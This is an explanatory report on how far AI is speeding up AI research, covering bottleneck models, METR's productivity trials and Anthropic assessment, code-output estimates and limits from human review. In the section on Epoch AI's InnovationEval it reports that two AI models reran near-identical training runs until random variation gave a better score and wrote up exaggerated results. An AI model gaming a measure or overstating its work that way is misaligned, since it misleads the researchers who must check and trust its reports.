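Tom Davidson's Forethought paper converts economists' estimates into ceilings of 2 to 100. For AI research, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30, so he expects ρ to be between −0.2 and 0. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what unlimited labour could do. Most of the uses they discussed, such as testing an idea at a thousandth of the size, have no clear parallel in manufacturing.

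This argument does not use the economic data, but it depends on the same kind of judgement as the interviews, in which the middle answer was only 3.3. Davidson accepts that a sceptic could reply that the ceiling is low.

He also argues that economists measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers compared an imaginary company whose researchers all match its best employee with one whose researchers all match the median employee. Their median guess was that the first would progress six times as fast. Real companies already employ some of the best people, so they would gain less, but the answer suggests that more able researchers can make up for a shortage of chips better than extra researchers can.

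Algorithmic progress also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments on such models with the same chips. K in the CES formula then doubles, and so does the ceiling. A sceptic can answer that the company will use the freed computing power to train a more capable model, so the number of near-frontier experiments will stay the same.

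Davidson has two replies to that. The first is that researchers may learn to predict results from ever smaller experiments. The second is that algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past decade, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell because training runs grew much faster than the supply of AI chips. The second reply is weakened by the growth in the number of researchers over the same period, which may have made up for the drop in experiments. Companies also keep many results secret, so their progress depends on how many experiments each can run, and that number may not have fallen.

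Finally, there may be several ways to improve AI, and only one has to work. If large experiments need too much computing power, the copies could concentrate on fine-tuning, prompts or training data. How much this helps depends on how much those methods can improve AI without larger models.

### Thirteen years of growing experiments

History provides another argument against strong bottlenecks. The reader who invented Bob, the slow researcher with too many chips, estimates that computing power for AI experiments grew by a factor of about 100 million in the 13 years after 2012, when the image-recognition system AlexNet started the current boom. The number of people doing leading AI research grew by a factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. After allowing for duplicated work and differences in ability, the reader estimates that effective labour grew by a factor of about 100.

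Suppose ρ was −0.4 and the two inputs had equal weights in 2012. Raising 100 to the power −0.4 gives 0.16, while raising 100 million to that power gives 0.0006. Computing power's effective weight would therefore have fallen from 50 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Companies should then have lost almost all interest in buying chips, but they wanted as many as they could get. So the version of the bottleneck model that uses raw computing power as the input is almost certainly wrong.

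The usual reply is that the size of a meaningful experiment grew too, so a test that was impressive in 2012 would be trivial now. If the number of near-frontier experiments stayed about the same while effective labour grew tenfold, which is Davidson's own rough guess, labour's weight would have fallen only to 28 per cent. That is close to researchers' share of the cost of developing models, which an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts at about a third. The match is not strong evidence, since nobody measured the weights in 2012.

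But research on models smaller than today's largest can also be worthwhile. Researchers developed batch normalisation (a way to make training more stable) and the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) when models were far smaller, and companies still use both ideas or their descendants. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* suggests that a company with abundant AI labour could stop enlarging its models, which would leave it enough chips for many experiments close to its chosen size. The commenter estimates that the company would give up a factor of about 1,000 in training compute, equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress.

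That could be worthwhile if it made research ten times faster, but it would fail if the next important method worked only on larger models. Nobody could have developed today's reasoning models by experimenting on GPT-2, however carefully they planned, because GPT-2 was not capable enough for the method to show any benefit.

### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask people who expect a small speed-up to consider the opposite change. They describe three companies that use the same total computing power, measured in years of work by an Nvidia H100 chip.

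| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Typical mix at a leading AI company | Among the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

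AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. To them, a calendar year seems to last 50 years, and chips seem to run at a fiftieth of their normal speed.

Greenblatt and Lifland think that SlowCorp would achieve no more in its week than NormalCorp achieves in a tenth of its year. If having slower, fewer and weaker researchers would reduce progress that much, then having faster, more numerous and better ones should bring a similar gain. They guess that AutomatedCorp would make progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. Anyone who expects much less has to explain why extra labour would stop helping at just the level human researchers happen to have reached.

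Under the CES formula, someone who believes in bottlenecks can accept that SlowCorp would be hopeless and still expect a modest gain from automation. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that larger teams waste more effort, so AutomatedCorp's 50-fold increase in staff and SlowCorp's fivefold decrease each change effective labour by roughly a factor of three. When differences in speed are included and ability is ignored, effective labour is about 155 times lower at SlowCorp than at NormalCorp and 160 times higher at AutomatedCorp. With equal weights, Cobb–Douglas makes SlowCorp 12 times less productive than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp nearly 13 times more productive, which is the symmetry Greenblatt and Lifland expect. But if ρ is −0.4, SlowCorp is 37 times less productive and AutomatedCorp only 4 times more.

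Greenblatt and Lifland recognise this objection and compare it to growing wheat, where 100 times less water would greatly reduce the harvest but 100 times more would hardly increase it. They reply that computing power for AI research has already grown more than ten-million-fold without either input becoming useless, so today's balance is unlikely to be special. The thought experiment therefore depends on the historical argument, and someone who counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power can reject both.

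Readers also raised practical objections. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher and too little time to finish a normal training run, and it would do badly at first because nobody has designed research methods for such conditions. If AI research had developed under them, SlowCorp would have automated far more of its testing and might not be so far behind. The same reasoning suggests that AutomatedCorp would start slowly and improve as it adapted, though the improvement may not show in the first weeks of automation.

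Another reader worried that 1,000 AI research groups might have the same 20 insights 50 times over, and expected a tenfold speed-up instead of a twentyfold one. Greenblatt and Lifland assume the AI researchers are diverse enough to avoid this, but copies of one model may not be.

### Better data or bigger training runs

The historical arguments all treat algorithmic progress as the product of labour and experiments. Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI questioned this in 2026. His best guess is that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to 50-fold. At that rate, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, would differ in efficiency by a factor of about a million, although their designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks two things help to explain how such similar designs could differ so much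 in efficiency.

Better training data is one way to save compute. Companies have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and to synthetic data, which AI systems write. A small model can also learn from a larger one's outputs, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the model it learned from, with 3 per cent of the training compute. Such figures exaggerate the saving because they leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

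This explanation supports the labour-scaling model. AI copies could select and write training data and build practice tasks without ever larger training runs, although they would still use chips to write the data and to test whether it helped. The explanation also fits the recent past, when models improved a good deal without much growth in training compute.

The other explanation is that some methods save more computing power as models grow. Ho cites experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued to 10^23 operations, about the size of a large training run in their data, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. If that extrapolation is right, a factor of more than 3,000 came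 from training larger models rather than from further ideas.

This supports the bottleneck model, because a company whose training runs had stopped growing would have missed most of the benefit, however many researchers it had. Even perfectly planned experiments would not have helped, since the shortage is of computing power for final training runs. Defenders of labour-scaling can reply that somebody first had to invent the Transformer, and that AI researchers might find other methods that bring gains at the sizes companies can already afford. The evidence is also limited, because the experiments used at most 10^18 operations and Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate the trend 100,000-fold beyond that.

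Ho expects computing power to be a strong bottleneck, but still gives about a 15 per cent chance that algorithmic progress could reach a factor of 100,000 within a year. Davidson puts the chance of that much progress in a year, with no new chips, at 10 to 40 per cent. A 100,000-fold gain would equal five years of progress if efficiency now improves tenfold a year, or more than ten years if it improves only threefold a year, as some other estimates suggest.

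## Measuring how far AI has already sped up AI research

AI systems now do enough of the work at leading AI companies that people can measure their effect on research. The most detailed figures concern Anthropic. They include staff estimates, counts of code and a study by outside evaluators, and they range from almost no benefit to a labour multiplier of 12. The methods measure different things, which explains much of the spread.

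### Asking the staff

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a model then available only inside the company. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have pursued anyway. Anthropic found this plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

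Such an answer can easily overstate how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on important work that would have taken 45 hours without AI, and the other 10 hours on dashboards and tidying that would have taken 115. All of this would have taken 160 hours without AI, so she can honestly report that AI made her 4 times as productive. But she would never have built the dashboards by hand. If they are worth nothing to the research, she has done 45 hours' worth of useful work in 40 hours, a labour multiplier of about 1.1. Anthropic tried to exclude such cases by asking about projects that people would have pursued even without AI, but respondents may not have made the distinction.

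Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the 4x productivity figure meant. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he guessed with low confidence that the labour multiplier was about 1.55, and thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would give an answer closer to 1.5 than to 4.

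In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its model Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR said that the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It recommended larger surveys with better wording, but its own research had led it to doubt that people can judge their productivity at all.

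Staff have since become much more enthusiastic, and by November they were informally reporting a multiplier of about 12 from the company's internal models, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

### A controlled trial that people stopped wanting to join

METR's doubts came from a trial it ran between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source programmers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (95 per cent confidence interval: 2 to 39 per cent). The programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

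That result describes the tools of early 2025 and has little bearing on the systems of late 2026. It is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports, because people who had just done the work were wrong even about whether AI had helped or hurt.

METR (2026) started a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, who did more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI and the new ones took 4 per cent less, which would make them 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast. Both confidence intervals included the possibility of no effect. In February 2026 METR announced that it no longer trusted the design, because AI had become so popular that some people refused to join a study that would make them do half their tasks without it. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do by hand.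 One of them finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to 2 hours each. The list then takes 68 hours instead of 100, so AI makes the programmer about 1.5 times as fast. If the programmer withholds from the trial three of the four tasks on which AI helps, the remaining tasks take 62 hours instead of 70, a speedup of only about 1.1 times. Random assignment cannot correct this, because the programmer removes the tasks before they are assigned.

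METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each task took, because they worked on other things while they waited. METR concluded that AI probably sped people up more than it had measured, but that the trial is very weak evidence of how much. It has considered paying more for shorter trials or setting the tasks itself. Assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop people from withholding tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

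### Eight times as much code

Anthropic can measure its code output directly. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged 8 times as much code per person per day as they had from 2021 to 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what the figure would imply if the new code were as good as the old. He treated research as a combination of coding and everything else. In the Cobb–Douglas version, if coding took half of researchers' time before AI and AI helps with nothing else, then:

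labour multiplier = 8^0.5 = 2.83

The multiplier depends on the assumption that coding takes half of the time, which is roughly the median of the guesses Kwa collected. If coding took only a third, as Narayanan estimated for software engineers, the multiplier would be 2.

The speedup depends surprisingly little on how easily coding can replace other work. The table shows Kwa's results for three elasticities of substitution between the two, assuming researchers divide their time sensibly.

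| Elasticity | How much faster AI makes coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

When coding and other work depend on each other, researchers respond to faster coding by spending more time on the other work. They could then produce 8 times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would free a lot of time. When coding can replace other work, researchers spend more time coding, so a smaller gain per hour explains the same output. These effects cancel almost exactly when code output rises about 7.4-fold, which is close to 8.

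The same reasoning gives some evidence against strong bottlenecks between research tasks. If research required coding and other work in fixed proportions, researchers who once spent half their time coding could at most double their code, however fast AI made coding, because they would have to double their other work too. An eightfold rise in code is incompatible with fixed proportions if researchers are acting sensibly. But this elasticity is between coding and other thinking, so it does not show how well thinking can replace chips.

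Kwa's estimate falls when the new code is less valuable than the old. If AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, his multiplier is between 2.33 and 2.66. AI systems may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 would reduce the real increase in code from eightfold to 4.4-fold, and his multiplier to between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also write programs they hardly need, perhaps because writing them has become fun.

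Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, thinks these problems could undermine the argument. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is only about 2.5-fold. Kwa's first formula then gives a multiplier of 1.6, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but he says this could also be too low because AI probably helps with more than code. If AI made everything else 1.3 times as fast, the multiplier would rise from 2.83 to 3.2.

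### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic in autumn 2026 avoided most of these problems by measuring the models that the research produced. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the analysis.

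The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR found that this number had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval does not cover every source of error. When METR varied its methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Overall, METR judged that progress was about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

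METR lists an unusually slow earlier period among the reasons why the true acceleration could be smaller than measured. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the index would normally rise 10 points a year, but rose only 8 points a year in the earlier period because of bad luck. A later rise of 15.2 points a year would then be 1.9 times the earlier rate but only about 1.5 times the normal one. Anthropic's models are also approaching full marks on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure. The index covers tasks with clear answers, so METR is unsure how far the result applies to other work.

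Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos arrived and no lasting change in pace. Adding the newest internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a single jump a much less plausible explanation. Outsiders who rely on released models may therefore notice an acceleration late.

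METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

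Readers cannot check the most important parts of this reasoning, because Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic says this information could help other developers move faster. That is believable, especially if the removed evidence shows which methods work, but the public has to trust METR's judgement as a result.

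There are some grounds for doing so. METR openly criticised the redactions, although it recognised that it could lose access to companies in future as a result. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict check the person's work.

### Whether Anthropic had reached its twofold threshold

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, to meet the threshold the company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly result from AI automating research rather than from growth in computing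 power or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic published a risk report that described a significant but less than twofold speed-up from AI. METR also read a private version, in which the central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

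METR was right about the wording. When the uncertainty runs from 1.3 to 3, the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical meaning, and a reader of the public version could easily have imagined a figure of 1.3. But METR and Anthropic disagreed less than this may suggest. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

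Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic agreed that it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The policy requires only that the company expect the doubling, so the company's announcement settles whether it has met the threshold. It is less certain that AI had already doubled the pace. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained past rate, which may be higher than the average rate that METR used. The share of the increase due to AI also matters. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. At that share, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times the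 baseline for AI alone to double it.

### From labour to progress

A labour multiplier of 4 and a doubling of progress may sound inconsistent, but they fit together fairly well. Greenblatt's conversion has two steps. The first gives the speed-up of algorithmic progress from the labour multiplier, L, and the increase in experiment compute, K:

algorithmic speed-up = L^0.55 × K^0.45

With experiment compute unchanged, a multiplier of 4 gives 4^0.55, or about 2.15. The second step allows for the progress that comes from larger training runs. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and a third to training compute, which AI labour does not speed up:

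overall speed-up = 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 = about 1.75

This is the speed-up at one moment, before diminishing returns take effect. Greenblatt also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and using them changes the result a lot. The table applies his method to the main estimates of the labour multiplier.

| Source of the estimate | Labour multiplier | Speed-up, exponent 0.3 | Speed-up, exponent 0.55 | Speed-up, exponent 0.7 |
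|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess, April 2026 | 1.55 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Kwa's first calculation | 2.83 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's poll, March 2026 | 4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Informal staff reports, November 2026 | 12 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

Doubling the speed of overall progress requires algorithmic progress to be 2.5 times as fast. That takes a labour multiplier of about 5.3 with Greenblatt's preferred exponents, 3.7 if labour's exponent is 0.7, and 21 if it is 0.3. Kwa's threshold is lower, at 3.5, because it is for doubling the speed of algorithmic progress alone. Greenblatt says a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about 8.

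In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require about ten times the productivity gain it was then seeing. If that gain was a multiplier of 4, doubling progress would have required a multiplier of about 40, which corresponds to an exponent for labour of only 0.25. Greenblatt was very sceptical, because by his own formula a multiplier of 40 would speed up progress more than 5 times. He suspected that either the poll did not measure a labour multiplier or Anthropic was using an unpublished model that made its situation look less urgent.

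### From progress back to labour

Cotra reasons in the opposite direction, from METR's measurement of progress to the labour that must have produced it. If overall progress doubled in speed but growth in training compute did not accelerate, algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and experiment compute have equal weights in a Cobb–Douglas function, the labour multiplier is the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or between 4 and 9.

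Cotra then adds diminishing returns. When algorithms improve faster, researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, so a labour multiplier that doubles the pace at first will be too small six months later. Suppose research effort normally has to grow by 50 per cent a year to keep algorithmic progress steady, and ordinary growth in staff and chips supplies that. At 2.5 times the pace, effort has to grow 2.8-fold a year, and AI has to supply the difference. A labour multiplier of 6.3 would be enough at the start, but it would have to reach about 11.5 after six months. The 50 per cent is invented, but the example shows how Cotra gets from a range of 4 to 9 to a rough figure of 10.

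She notes that her figure fits surprisingly well with the 12 that staff report. The agreement is encouraging, but each number could be wrong by a large factor, and METR's trial showed how badly people can misjudge their own speed. A figure of 10 is also hard to reconcile with the code figures. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and even an eightfold gain in every part of the job would give only 8. Anthropic's internal models have improved since the quarter that Kwa studied and may now save people a lot of thinking as well as typing, but nobody has published a measurement that shows this.

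Cotra's conclusion also depends on the formula. The next table shows the labour multiplier needed to make algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast if labour and experiment compute had equal weights and experiment compute did not increase.

| ρ | Labour multiplier needed |
|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | 6.3 |
| −0.2 | 7.7 |
| −0.4 | 10.8 |
| −1 | impossible |

When ρ is −1, no amount of labour can more than double algorithmic progress. If METR's central estimate is right and labour alone caused the acceleration, the strongest versions of the bottleneck model are wrong about AI research. That would be a major finding, because neither the historical record nor AI companies' purchasing data could establish it. A weaker bottleneck would still be possible, and it might have little visible effect until the multiplier was much larger.

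### How much of the credit belongs to chips

More compute for experiments, as well as more labour, may have contributed to the acceleration. Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to give them more chips to test those ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from experiment compute.

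Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's exponents, 0.55 for research labour and 0.45 for experiment compute. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company responds by increasing experiment compute K-fold, algorithmic progress becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. AI labour then accounts for 55 per cent of the speed-up and chips for 45 per cent. METR attributes 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, and splitting that share in the same proportions gives 44 per cent for AI labour and 36 per cent for chips.

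Experiment compute was already growing quickly before the acceleration, so chips can explain part of the acceleration only if Anthropic has more experiment compute than the earlier trend would have given it. The table shows what different amounts would imply if algorithmic progress is going 2.5 times as fast and nothing else has changed. It divides the credit the way Tadepalli does.

| Experiment compute, compared with its earlier trend | Labour multiplier needed | Labour's share of the credit |
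|---|---|---|
| Same | 5.3 | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 3.8 | 80% |
| 2 times | 3.0 | 66% |
| 2.5 times | 2.5 | 55% |

Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 matches the bottom row exactly, so a modest labour multiplier and a large supply of chips would explain METR's result without anyone becoming ten times faster. A little over 1.5 times the expected compute would bring labour's share below METR's 80 per cent. Both explanations are therefore possible. They differ on how much compute Anthropic had, which the company could check.

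The public data give Tadepalli's full adjustment only limited support. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If spending grew steadily at that rate, total compute did not rise far above its trend, and any extra chips for experiments had to come from training runs or from serving customers. A company that had used a fifth of its chips for experiments could raise that share to half, but one that had used a third would have to raise it to five sixths, leaving very little for customers. However, an average over three years could hide a recent jump, and the spending figures do not separate experiments from other uses.

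Each additional chip moved to experiments also costs the company more, because it has to give up more valuable uses. With Greenblatt's exponents, if this cost rose about 2.4-fold with every doubling of the chips used for experiments, a company that weighs costs against benefits would stop at the point where labour gets 80 per cent of the credit. Such a steep rise is conceivable when chips are scarce and customers are waiting for them.

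METR saw far more data than Tadepalli and may have allowed for experiment compute in its guess of 80 per cent, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for that guess. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between safety and capabilities research, but Anthropic dropped the check midway. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how the company allocates compute. If those reports separate experiments from training and go back to 2024, they could resolve most of this dispute.

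Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then neither increase would have happened without AI, and AI deserves all the credit for both. Tadepalli's way of dividing the credit is more useful for forecasting, however. If experiment compute contributed nearly half of the gain, a further gain of the same kind will need many more chips, and a law restricting chips would slow research considerably.

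### Whether AI can innovate unaided

All of these measurements concern AI systems working with people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether AI systems can do a whole research project alone. The models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a better method for the later stages of training a model. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a method recently published by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper or could use the internet.

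On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's improvement, but it also made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown, the figure was 15 per cent, and most of the idea seems to have come from earlier work. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Their write-ups exaggerated the results, so the human researchers had to check everything.

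Newer models, which had probably been trained on the paper, did better but still failed to match it. Having the right idea was evidently not enough, because they also had trouble carrying it out.

This comparison is demanding because each AI system had to match a proven success on a single problem, whereas human researchers have many ideas that fail and publish mainly the ones that work. A company could run hundreds of such attempts and keep the best, if it could tell which results were real. The test is still strong evidence against the idea that AI systems could already replace Anthropic's researchers.

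AI does much better when a person has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one part of research judgement, the ability to design experiments and learn from them. They set eight problems in AI research and recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem. The experts and the AI systems only proposed experiments, and a separate AI agent did all the coding, so differences in programming skill could not affect the outcome. Each expert and AI system had 40 hours on one advanced chip.

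The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with 2.3 times less computing time (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.4), at about a thirtieth of the cost. In the bottleneck model, better choices of experiment have the same effect as more chips. If the result held for all of a company's research, it would be equivalent to a K of 2.3, which would speed up algorithmic progress by a further 1.45 times in Greenblatt's formula.

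There are two reasons to expect less in practice. First, the problems were easy to score and gave quick feedback, unlike much of the research at a leading company. Second, although this measure of efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, the quality of the final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. AI systems are reaching the experts' level much sooner than before, but their progress beyond that level is much slower.

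Anthropic's tests show a similar contrast. When asked to make a training program run faster, a goal with an obvious measure of success, Claude achieved an average speedup of about 3-fold in May 2025 and 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic also tested judgement by asking models what they would do next at 129 points where a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path. A separate copy of Claude that could see how the work turned out preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. An AI system that replaced all of the researchers' choices with its own would therefore correct many mistakes but also replace many good decisions with worse ones.

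METR found much the same division of labour inside Anthropic. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. Any speed-up from AI so far has therefore come from systems that still depend on people to choose the problems and recognise false results.

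## Estimating the limit set by human review

As long as AI systems depend on people to choose problems and recognise false results, research can go only as fast as those people can work. A forecaster should estimate separately how fast people can direct, check and approve research. Directing means choosing what to work on and what to try next, checking means finding out whether a result is right, and approving means taking responsibility for letting others use it. In drug development, company managers direct the research and statisticians check the trial data, but only the regulator can approve the drug. In software, one engineer often does all three jobs, so a complaint about slow "review" could refer to any of them.

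### How quickly people are handing over each job

The clearest evidence on how well models can direct research is Anthropic's next-step test, in which a copy of Claude compared models' suggestions with what researchers had done. In cases where the researcher had chosen badly, Claude rated the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, as better 51 per cent of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64 per cent.

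A gain of 13 points in five months is fast, but in the control set, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. On these figures, if a quarter of a researcher's choices were bad, an AI system would make the better choice only 31 per cent of the time. It would do so more than half the time only if more than 68 per cent of the researcher's choices were bad. The researcher could ask for a suggestion at every step and keep whichever option looked better, but would then still have to think about every step. Anthropic published no trend for the control set, so outsiders can't tell how fast the models are catching up with researchers' good decisions.

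People can also direct the work less often. In another Anthropic project, AI agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and decided how to score it, and the agents designed every experiment. Two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. However, the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

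Checking is harder to hand over than the falling error rate suggests. By May 2026 Claude was completing 76 per cent of Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks without correction, up from 26 per cent six months earlier, though another copy of Claude judged whether it had succeeded. The share needing correction therefore fell by about two thirds, but the work of checking falls that much only if somebody knows in advance which tasks have gone wrong. Otherwise a person has to look at all of them.

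Approval depends more on who is accountable for mistakes than on what AI can do. A software company can already choose to let AI approve its code, but a new drug needs a regulator's approval however good the drug company's AI becomes.

### Why review becomes the limit suddenly

Suppose a reviewer can deal with an average of 10 items a day. If items arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from arrival to decision:

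days in the system = 1/(capacity − arrivals)

| Arrivals per day | Average days in the system | Average number of items in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 | 99 |
| 12 | No average, because it keeps rising | 2 more every day |

Raising arrivals from 5 to 8 a day adds about a third of a day to the delay, which few people would notice. Raising them from 8 to 9.5, an increase of 19 per cent, makes the delay four times as long. The reviewer cannot use quiet hours to review work that has not yet arrived, so when there is little spare capacity, each busy spell leaves a backlog that takes a long time to clear.

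If 12 items arrive each day and reviewers can finish only 10, the backlog keeps growing. After 50 days about 100 items are waiting, and a new one has to wait ten days for its turn. However many more items AI produces, reviewers still finish only 10 a day. Amdahl's law describes this kind of ceiling, but a team may see little sign of it until they have almost reached it. A forecaster who measured delays while reviewers still had time to spare would badly underestimate the delays that follow when more items arrive.

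### Code review at Anthropic and elsewhere

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that human code review had become a new bottleneck as staff produced more code. Its engineers now merge eight times as much code as before. If they used to spend a tenth of their time reading each other's code, reading eight times as much at the same speed would take eight tenths of their time, and ten times as much would take all of it. The company also has far more ideas and new projects than it can pursue, so its capacity to direct work is under strain too.

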